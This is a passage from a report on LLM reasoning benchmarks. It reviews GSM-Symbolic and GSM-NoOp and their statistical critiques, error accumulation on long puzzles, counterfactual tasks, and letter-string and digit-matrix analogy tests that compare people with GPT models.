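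Ordinary addition was an exception. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors followed no regular curve until the researchers made it use one particular method, which suggests that it had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

If errors accumulate, breaking up a task and catching mistakes along the way should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did this for Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A single model would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million per move to have even a 50% chance of doing the same. But the system's designers decided how to divide the work, so its success doesn't show that a model could organise the task itself.

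### What accumulated errors do not explain

Accumulated errors can explain why accuracy collapses on long puzzles and why including a solution method in the prompt may not help. If a model can already produce the method but makes occasional errors in carrying it out, repeating the method in the prompt does not prevent those errors. DeepSeek-R1's results fit this explanation well. It solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. Given the eight-disk result, a constant error rate predicts about 3% accuracy with nine disks, or less than one success in 25 attempts on average.

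Shojaee and colleagues object that R1 also collapsed, one disk earlier, when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. Unlucky random choices therefore probably didn't cause the collapse. Errors in the calculation behind each choice could still have caused it, since they can occur without any randomness.

Claude's results are harder to explain with a constant error rate. A model whose first error typically comes around move 40 is wrong on roughly 2% of moves, and would solve only about half of the five-disk puzzles. Claude solved nearly all of them. It made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Its error rate per move must therefore have depended on the size of the puzzle, even in the early moves. Larger positions may be harder to keep track of, or the model may have switched to a less reliable method. The format used in *LEAD* (2026)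 could help to distinguish these possibilities. The model writes down the position after every move, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the pieces.

This explanation also doesn't fit River Crossing with three pairs, because the solution takes only 11 moves. A model that fails almost every time at that length must be making large errors, probably in finding a valid plan.

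Accumulated small errors don't explain GPT-3's multiplication results either. Three-digit by three-digit problems need nine one-digit products, and four-digit by four-digit problems need 16. If GPT-3 got 99% of the smaller problems right, errors in the extra products would lower its accuracy only to about 98% on the larger ones. But it failed on almost all of them, so it had learned a procedure that worked only for the sizes it had trained on. The light-switch networks are even clearer evidence that accumulated errors aren't the cause, because they failed on sequences with exactly as many steps as those in training.

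## Mirzadeh's tests with altered school maths problems

School maths problems usually take only a few steps, so accumulated errors should matter much less than in a puzzle with hundreds of moves. The problems are also easy to alter without changing how they are solved. For example, a problem about how many toys Sophie bought can be rewritten to be about Valeria, with different numbers. A model that solves the original should also solve the new version, unless it only remembers the answer to Sophie's problem.

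Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple applied this idea on a large scale in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a year before Mirzadeh co-wrote *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested 25 language models on altered versions of GSM8K questions and concluded that such models try to replicate solution steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. Several of their results are weaker than they first looked, because chance and the greater difficulty of the altered questions partly explain them.

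### From 100 questions to 5,000

The researchers took 100 questions from the GSM8K test and turned each into a template by replacing its names and numbers with variables. In one original question, Sophie has building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings for her nephew, and then buys a tube of bouncy balls. The solver is given the new total and must work out how many balls were in the tube. A shortened form of the template would be: "{name} has {x} blocks, {y} animals and {z} rings for her {family}. A tube of balls brings the total to {total}. How many balls were in it?"

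| Variable | Original | Allowed values | One generated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Sophie | A list of names | Valeria |
| Family member | Nephew | Nephew, cousin, brother | Nephew |
| Blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 71 |
| Animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 47 |
| Rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 238 |
| Balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 90 |

A program picks values at random so that the four kinds of toy add up to the total. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, which gave them 50 sets of 100 questions. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and looked again at any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

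Of the 25 models, 21 were open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four came from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. Every prompt began with eight solved problems and asked for a step-by-step solution. All but the two o1 models always wrote the most probable next token, so random word choices did not cause the differences between sets.

All 50 versions of a question have the same solution steps as the public original. A model that had memorised those steps and could do the arithmetic would get every version right, so the test can detect memorised answers but not memorised methods.

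### New names, new numbers and extra clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues first changed only the names, then only the numbers, then both. The table gives average accuracy for six of the models:

| Model | Original 100 | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
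| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.0% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |

When only the names changed, none of these models lost as much as a point of accuracy, and five of the six did slightly better. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy for four of them. This pattern would appear if the models had memorised answers, because a model that remembers "14" is still right if Sophie becomes Valeria but not if the numbers change. It would also appear if the new numbers were harder to calculate with. Phi-3-medium fits neither explanation well, since it lost nothing when only the numbers changed but 6.5 points when both names and numbers changed.

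GPT-4o scored 95% on the original problems and 94.9% on the altered versions. The best models of 2024 also showed little or no drop on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K.

The researchers then made the questions longer. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. GSM-P1 adds a clause to each question. Here, the rate falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. GSM-P2 adds another clause, a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the call costs $18. An easier version, GSM-M1, removes a clause from the original question.

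| Model | One clause fewer (M1) | Standard | One clause more (P1) | Two more (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 84.4% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-mini | 94.9% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% |
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

When the researchers fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, it improved slightly on new questions of that type but got worse on harder questions with two extra clauses.

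Mirzadeh and colleagues based their conclusion on three results. Accuracy varied between sets that differed only in names and numbers, was usually lower than on the original questions, and fell faster and varied more as clauses were added. They argue that a solver using formal logic would show none of these patterns, whereas searching the training data for similar problems would get harder as questions got longer.

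### What chance can do with 100 questions

The original questions are a small sample. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of that share, its typical distance from the model's true accuracy, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3 percentage points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

Such a model could easily score anywhere from 84% to 96%, so a drop of a few points between the originals and the altered versions may be chance. The average over 5,000 altered questions is much more stable, but that does not make the score on the originals any more precise. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too small on tests of this size, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

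Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) applied this reasoning to the published scores within weeks of the paper's release. They compared each model's accuracy on the 100 originals with its accuracy on the 5,000 altered questions, using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the true accuracies are equal. For 21 of the 25 models, this probability was above 5%, so the difference was not statistically significant. Three models did significantly worse on the altered questions and one, Llama3-8B, did significantly better. A version of this critique appeared in 2025 as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, in the blog series of the ICLR conference, which also published GSM-Symbolic.

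Two of those four exceptions probably come from a mistake in the published table. It lists 74.6% accuracy on the altered questions for both the basic version of Llama3-8B and the version trained to follow instructions, although they scored 55.8% and 76.0% on GSM8K. It also lists the same accuracy for both versions of Gemma-7B. When other researchers reran the basic models, Llama3-8B scored lower on the altered questions than on GSM8K instead of higher, and Gemma-7B's drop shrank from 24 points to 0.3.

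A decline can be real even when it is not statistically significant for single models. Most of the models scored lower on the altered questions, whereas chance alone should raise about as many scores as it lowers. Ivanova and colleagues therefore also tested seven models from different families together. They found a decline that was significant at the 5% level but not at the stricter 1% level. The evidence was weaker when they chose the smallest model from each family instead of the largest.

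Occasional mistakes can also explain most of the variation between sets. A solver that uses the right method but sometimes slips will do better on some sets than on others by chance, and its scores will vary more as its accuracy approaches 50%. For 100 independent questions, the expected standard deviation is 2.2 points at 95% accuracy and 5 points at 50%. On the questions with two extra clauses, GPT-4o's standard deviation was 3.4 points, compared with an expected 3.2. For Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini it was about 6, compared with an expected 5, a modest excess that this argument does not explain.

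### Two statistical tests with opposite faults

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues run their own test and find significant differences for nearly all the models whose results they show in detail. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, and let readers decide which assumptions are better.

Neither test suits the data well. Apple's compares the average of the 50 sets with the original score, which it treats as exact. Gemma2-9B's results varied by 3 points from set to set, so the average of 50 sets has a standard error of only 0.4 points, and almost any gap looks significant. But the original score of 87% comes from just 100 questions.

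Fisher's test allows for this uncertainty but treats the original and altered questions as unrelated, even though each altered question has the same structure as one of the originals. If the original 100 happen to include many easy problems, so do all the altered sets. Ignoring this pairing makes real differences harder to detect.

A simple compromise is to treat the original questions as a 51st set. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of 3 points, so its original score of 87% is more than 2.5 standard deviations above average, which would be unusual for a random set. Phi-3.5-mini's original score was only 1.7 standard deviations above average, and GPT-4o's was almost exactly average. By this measure, only some of the drops are larger than chance would usually produce.

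Mirzadeh and colleagues also reply that someone who truly understands a question should solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so the expected variation in scores is close to zero. For example, a pupil who can do every primary school problem and no secondary school problem will score exactly 50% every time on an even mixture of the two. Ivanova and colleagues answer that people and models both make slips unrelated to reasoning, such as copying a number wrongly.

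The results with new names are the Apple group's best evidence here, because the arithmetic stays the same. Gemma2-9B's score still varied by 2 points between sets, as much as it would if the model had an even chance of getting each of 16 of the 100 questions right and its results on the other 84 never changed. This is a weakness, because names should not affect the answer. However, changing the names turned wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse. The model was unreliable on some questions, which is different from having memorised them.

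### The altered questions had larger numbers

Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the published template for Sophie's problem cannot produce the original question. The original total, 62, is below the permitted range of 100 to 500, and the original answer, 14, is below the range of 85 to 200. The altered versions therefore need harder sums.

To estimate the effect, they gave two models additions of different lengths and calculated how often each would get all the arithmetic in this problem right. Phi-3.5-mini would succeed 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones that include the original values. This 4.5-point gap is not far from the 5.9-point fall in the model's overall score. For Llama3-8B, the gap was only 0.8 points. These figures come from a single template, so they show that the choice of numbers can affect accuracy, but not how much it did across the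 test.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic in Gemma2-9B's written solutions. It got 98.9% of calculations right on the original GSM8K questions and 98.3% on the altered ones. In a solution with four calculations, this would reduce the chance of getting them all right from about 96% to 93%, so arithmetic slips explain perhaps 2 of the 8 points the model lost. When the questions had two extra clauses, 97.1% of its calculations were right. Even if those solutions had six calculations each, it would get all of them right 84% of the time, but it answered only 42% of the questions correctly, so most of its wrong answers must have come from choosing the wrong calculations.

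That is a failure of reasoning in the ordinary sense, but not necessarily a sign of memorisation. A solver that has learned a general method imperfectly will also make more mistakes on more complicated questions. o1-preview did as well with two extra clauses as with none, so even in 2024 the fall did not occur in every language model.

### A model that allows for easy and hard questions

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test with 20 of the open models and used a statistical method that takes account of the shared templates. Their mixed model, as statisticians call it, estimates the probability p of a correct answer to a version of question q as

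$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_q$$

Here V is 0 for an original question and 1 for an altered one, and u represents how easy question q is for the language model in either version. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of altering the questions, which the researchers report as an odds ratio, e to the power β₁. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that altering a question halves the odds of a correct answer, for example from 4 to 1 (80%) to 2 to 1 (67%). To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 2,000 times, each time with a random selection of the 100 templates.

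The effect was significant for 8 of the 20 models. If altering the questions made no difference, about one of 20 tests would be significant by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

This is much weaker than the original claim that all models decline, but the other 12 models aren't evidence that altering the questions is harmless. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. The instruction-trained Llama3-8B's drop of 7 points was not statistically significant, and its results are consistent with anything from no effect to a large one. The 19 declines are not independent evidence, though, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, all the models would have scored higher on them.

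The researchers found that they did. The numbers in the altered questions tend to be larger than in the originals, and the difference is far too consistent to be chance. They then added the size of the numbers to the formula:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 \gamma + u_q, \qquad \gamma = \sum \log_{10} n$$

The sum runs over every whole number n written in digits in the question. (In the calculation itself, the researchers subtract the average value of γ.) For Sophie's problem γ is 5.1, and for Valeria's it is 7.4. The table gives the odds ratios for the eight models, before and after this change:

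| Model | Original | Altered | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 (not significant) |
| Gemma2-9B, basic version | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama3-8B, basic version | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
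| Gemma-7B, instruction-trained | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 (not significant) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 (not significant) |

Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers account for the significant result in half of the cases. This somewhat overstates the role of larger numbers. The effect does shrink a lot for Phi-3.5-mini, but for Gemma-2B the odds ratio moves only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the result loses its significance because it was already close to the threshold. Larger numbers explain part of the decline for some models and none for others.

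### Different models failed for different reasons

Długosz and colleagues also changed how the eight models had to write their solutions. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic. It then scored 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the altered ones, so the drop seems to have come from errors in calculation, not in choosing the steps.

Gemma-2B no longer scored lower on the altered problems than on the originals when its solution had to begin with a list of the given quantities. The researchers suggest that it struggles to keep track of which number belongs to which object. But its score on the originals fell from 19% to 12%, so the gap closed mainly because the model did worse on those. The base version of Llama3-8B gave many empty answers in the new formats, apparently because it couldn't follow the layout and solve the problem at the same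 time.

Only Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B behaved as the pattern-matching account predicts. Their scores dropped only with the original style of prompt, and larger numbers did not explain the drops. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues found was that the models had reproduced patterns from their training data, though they add that extreme sensitivity to formatting could produce the same results.

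One wrong answer to Valeria's problem shows how hard it is to infer the cause of an error from a score. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 used the right quantities but added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted in the wrong order, taking the total of 238 from 158 to get −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. A benchmark scores this the same way as an answer recalled from the original question.

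### Corrected templates in 15 languages

A newer version of the test removes some of these faults. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) first repaired the English templates. They generated 20 versions of each, had Claude Opus 4.8 solve them, and reviewed every template on which it made a mistake. One question asked how much more likely one dice result was than another, without specifying whether the answer should be a ratio or a difference. Automatic checks also confirmed that each template could reproduce its original question. Native speakers then translated the templates into 14 other languages.

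The researchers tested several dozen open models, including some from 2025 and 2026. In English, accuracy was 1.7 points lower on the altered questions than on the originals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points lower to 0.6 points higher, so the English results are consistent with no effect. Across all 15 languages, accuracy was 3.1 points lower on the altered questions, and in Russian it was 5.5 points lower.

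The small English gap could come from the better templates, the newer models or both, since the study did not run the old templates for comparison. The gap in other languages is harder to interpret because the original questions were new translations, so a model is unlikely to have memorised their wording, although it might recognise the numbers. Gaps were no smaller for stronger models and no larger for languages with little text on the web.

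### Five small kiwis

The most striking results in GSM-Symbolic come from another variant, GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis in total, because their size doesn't affect the count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

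| Model | Altered questions | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Phi-3-mini scored more than 65 points lower than it did on the full GSM8K test. Ivanova and colleagues found the drops statistically significant for every model and consider them the most interesting results in the paper.

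Mirzadeh and colleagues think that the models turn phrases into operations without understanding them. For example, the models often multiply when a question mentions a discount, whatever the context. In another question, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the added clause says that prices were 10% lower last year. When asked what Liam should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

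This would be a shortcut. Nearly every number in a school maths problem is there for the solver to use, so the rule "use every number" works well on GSM8K but not on GSM-NoOp. The same habit can be sensible, though, because people generally mention things for a reason, and a reader who is told about five small kiwis may suppose that they don't count. The experiment did not include people, so it does not show how many would make the same mistake.

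### Worked examples that did not help

The researchers then tried to show the models that the clause was irrelevant. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question, all without the extra clause, so the model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. In another, the prompt contained eight different solved questions, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored.

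| Model | No irrelevant clause | Clause, usual examples | Clause, same question solved eight times | Clause, examples that ignore such clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 82.5% | 29.4% | 30.2% | 22.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.6% | 18.6% | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% | 16.2% | 62.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 8.2% | 4.7% | 48.3% | 3.1% |

Phi-3-medium and Llama3-8B barely improved with either kind of help. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign of deeper problems that examples cannot fix.

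The two weaker models' results complicate this interpretation. When the prompt included eight solutions to the same question, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B did far better than they had on ordinary questions. They probably got the right answer by copying the steps and so ignoring the clause, which is the simplest kind of pattern matching. The stronger models did not copy the steps, but apparently treated the clause as new information and adjusted the solution to fit it. Ivanova and colleagues similarly suggest that the results might mean the models struggle to match patterns in the prompt.

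The examples with irrelevant clauses are better evidence of a weakness, because they showed directly that such a clause can be ignored. A reader should have learned from eight of them to watch for an irrelevant clause in the ninth problem, but these models did not. The experiment covered only a few models, all of them small and from 2024.

### A re-run with audited clauses

In March 2026, an informal replication tested whether the added clauses were really irrelevant. Apple had released the altered questions but not the ones in GSM-NoOp, so the replicators made their own. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting clause for each of 1,000 altered questions, using the published examples as a guide, and 945 of the results were usable. GPT-5.5 then classified each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

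It judged only 117 of the 945, about 12%, to be irrelevant. One of these mentions a discount on purchases of 50 or more items when the customer is buying fewer. A typical rejected clause says that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the points total.

The replicators tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set of 945 questions, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. On the 117 audited questions, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The version of GPT-4o they used was current when the original paper came out, so newer models do not explain this result. They conclude that the models had mostly made reasonable guesses about unclear questions.

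This conclusion is uncertain, partly because a language model wrote the clauses, which may differ from Apple's in ways that matter. When Claude Opus 4.6 did its own audit, it also often disagreed with the first auditor about which clauses to keep. One kept 12% and the other 36%, and their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop disappeared with either selection, which supports the conclusion, but the disagreement means there was no settled standard of irrelevance.

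More seriously, the filter may have kept the easy cases. A clause about Luis's unpaid leave in February, in a question about a later month, is both clearly irrelevant and easy to ignore. The auditors were also language models, so they may have labelled a clause ambiguous when it was the kind that tends to mislead language models. If so, the tested models would do well on the remaining questions even if they had no general ability to recognise irrelevant information. Having people judge the clauses or answer the questions would avoid this problem. The audited set also has only 117 questions. At 95% accuracy, that gives a standard error of 2 points, so the test can rule out a fall of 30 points but not one of 3 or 4.

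The replication still limits how much the original drop can prove. GPT-4o lost 32 points on Apple's questions but almost nothing on questions whose added clauses an auditor found clearly irrelevant, so it can ignore at least some distractions of this kind. It is impossible to check how many of Apple's clauses were ambiguous while the questions remain unreleased, but the published examples suggest that not all of them were. The question about Liam asks what he should pay now and gives the current prices, so o1-preview was wrong to apply a discount.

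## Lewis and Mitchell's tests with unfamiliar analogies

An altered school maths problem still follows the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so a model can solve it with methods it has practised. To test for abstraction, researchers need problems with simple rules but unfamiliar objects. Analogies suit this because the solver has to find how some objects are related and apply the same relation to others. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell compared people and language models on analogies in reordered and invented alphabets. The models did much worse, which started a dispute about whether they had failed at analogy or only at counting.

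### The claim about GPT-3

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and applies the same change to another string. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The answer i j k e also fits, under the rule "replace the last letter with e". These problems therefore have no single correct solution, though researchers usually count only the more abstract answer as right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed such puzzles in the 1980s to study human analogy-making, since they require little knowledge beyond the alphabet.

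Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 on letter strings and three other types of analogy in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023). They compared it with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, 57 of whom did the letter strings. GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of letter-string problem, without any training on the task. The researchers concluded that it had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

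De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the four experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. They confirmed the findings on number grids and stories but not on letter strings, where Mixtral did not do better than people.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have trained on similar puzzles, since many web pages discuss them. Webb and colleagues had accepted this possibility during peer review. They later replied that they had invented many of their problems for the study, including the number grids, so GPT-3 could not simply have copied the answers from the web. Because neither side had access to GPT-3's training data, Hodel and West changed the puzzles so that familiar answers would no longer work.

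### Adding in base 9

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one convention changed, so that the method stays the same but the familiar answers do not. The term comes from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, who treat a task as a function f that turns a question x into an answer y under a set of conventions w:

$$y = f_w(x)$$

The sum 36 + 47 is 83 in base 10 and 84 in base 9. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. Adding 6 and 7 gives one nine with 4 left over, so you write 4 and carry 1. Anyone who understands carrying can do this, but memorising ordinary base-10 sums doesn't help.

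A model might fail only because it ignored the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much simpler question that tests whether the model has understood the changed convention. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given number. In base 9, the number after 8 is 10, so a model still working in base 10 would answer 9.

They changed the conventions of 11 tasks in this way. These are GPT-4's results on three of them, when the researchers asked it to think step by step:

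| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a Python program does | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

GPT-4 usually interpreted the changed rules correctly but often could not complete the task under them. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. It likewise did better on common ciphers than on rare ones.

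GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, so the lower score does not show that it had no method for base 9. They conclude that a model can both reason and recite, with some skills carrying over to the changed tasks and others tied to the usual conventions. They did not test people, but they expect that people could handle the changes given enough time.

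### Reordered and invented alphabets

Hodel and West applied this idea to letter strings by scrambling the alphabet. Their alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and every prompt listed it in full. They also used steps of two letters instead of one. For example, if x y l k becomes x y l b, because b comes two places after k, then t n j r should become t n j a. GPT-3 got less than 10% of such problems right when it had to supply a letter from the scrambled alphabet. When it only had to delete a repeated letter or rearrange the letters it was given, it did about as well as on the original problems. The 121 students who took the same test did well on all versions.

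Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and made seven alphabets of each type. Suppose only e and m swap places. Then m follows d and e follows l, so if a b c d becomes a b c m, i j k l becomes i j k e. They also replaced the letters with symbols. In an alphabet that runs % & # ! @, if % & # becomes % & !, then & # ! becomes & # @.

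Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 420 problems for each number of letters moved in the alphabet, including zero, and on 40 problems with symbols. The problems covered the six types of change in the original study, such as extending a sequence, sorting it or replacing a letter that is out of place. Every prompt stated the alphabet, and they used the best of three prompt formats. For comparison, they recruited 136 people online, who each attempted 14 problems.

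A later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), added harder problems and raised the number of participants to 263. In these problems, the new string also has a different form from the example. If a b c d becomes a b c e, the solver may have to change i i j j k k l l, where each letter appears twice, into i i j j k k m m. Other problems reverse the order of the letters or put an x after each one. The hardest combine three such differences.

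| Solver | Simplest problems | One difference | Two differences | Three differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

These averages combine ordinary and altered alphabets, so they don't show how much the alterations lowered accuracy. GPT-3's figure for one difference leaves out the symbol problems, which makes GPT-3 look better than it should. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet. The models' accuracy fell when letters were moved and fell sharply again when symbols replaced letters.

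Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, put the GPT models' accuracy in this experiment at about 60% with the ordinary alphabet. If that is right for GPT-4, which averaged 45.2% overall, it must have solved roughly 42% of the problems with altered alphabets. It was clearly less accurate on these, but it still solved many problems that it is very unlikely to have memorised.

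The contrast between people and models mostly disappears on the harder problems. With three differences, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet. With one difference, people also did much worse on symbols than on letters. Accuracy that is already low can't fall much further, so these problems are a poor test of whether a solver depends on a familiar alphabet. The evidence that people are more robust comes mainly from the simplest problems.

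Some of the answers scored as wrong were reasonable. Lewis and Mitchell examined samples of errors and found that 39% of people's errors fitted a valid alternative rule, such as "replace the last letter with e", compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Counting such answers as right would raise people's accuracy on the simplest problems to roughly 85% and GPT-4's to 57%, so the strict scoring did not create the gap.

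### Moving the blank in a grid of numbers

Webb, Holyoak and Lu had invented a test called digit matrices, modelled on the visual puzzles in intelligence tests. The solver receives a grid with three rows and three columns and must fill in a missing entry. In the example below, every row and every column contains the same three digits:

| Version | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
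| Original | 3 7 4 | 7 4 3 | 4 3 ? | 7 |
| Blank moved | 3 ? 4 | 7 4 3 | 4 3 7 | 7 |
| Symbols | & % @ | % @ & | @ & ? | % |

Other grids repeat one digit, count upwards or downwards, or combine the digits of two cells in a third. In the original test, the blank was always in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to random positions in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another. They left the counting grids out of the symbol version because symbols have no natural order. They recruited 301 people, and each solved ten grids.

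| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 was more accurate than people on the original grids, but its accuracy fell 33 points when the blank moved, while people did no worse. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 became substantially less accurate even on grids with a single rule. To check that the models understood the new format, the researchers showed them a simple grid with the blank in each of the nine positions and asked where it was. GPT-4 was right every time and GPT-3.5 was right six times.

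One possible explanation, which Lewis and Mitchell did not test, is that language models are trained to predict what comes next. If the blank is in the bottom right corner, the answer is the next entry in the grid. If the blank is in the middle, the model must use entries that come after the gap, and the answer no longer continues the grid. The prompt also told the models to give only the answer, so they couldn't first copy the grid into a more convenient order. If this explanation is right, their method would be a shortcut in a broad sense, because it continues a pattern and only works if the gap is at the end.

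Replacing every digit with a symbol, by contrast, barely affected either model, although grids of symbols should be at least as rare in training data as grids with a blank in the middle. The models must have been using rules about which entries were the same and which were different, regardless of what the entries were. This is abstraction in this report's sense, although limited to rules that do not depend on order.

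### Stories with the same plot

The third test used 18 sets of short stories that psychologists had written to study human analogy. In one, a mule called Julius finds some pears and suspects they are rotten. He wants to try them to find out, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver has to choose which of two other stories is more similar. Both are about a girl called Cindy who can't afford some records. In the correct story, she suspects the records are bad and wants to buy them to find out. In the other, she wants them, finds they are too expensive, and only then decides they are probably boring. The two stories about Cindy contain the same person, objects and events, but only the correct one has the same causes and effects as the story about Julius.

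| | Correct story first | Correct story second | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 100% (18 of 18) | 72% (13 of 18) | 86% |

GPT-4 did better than people overall but was more likely to choose the story that came first. The order did not affect people's answers. The evidence for this bias is limited because the test used only 18 stories. When the correct story moved from first to second, GPT-4's answer changed from right to wrong for five stories and from wrong to right for none. If order had no effect, five changes would all go the same way one time in 16. The original study's data show a similar difference, 89% against 61%, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

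Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often matched the first story sentence by sentence, so a solver could pick it from its wording alone. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. People also seem to have used this cue. GPT-4's larger fall amounts to five answers out of 36, and the researchers accept that there are too few stories to tell whether the difference is real.

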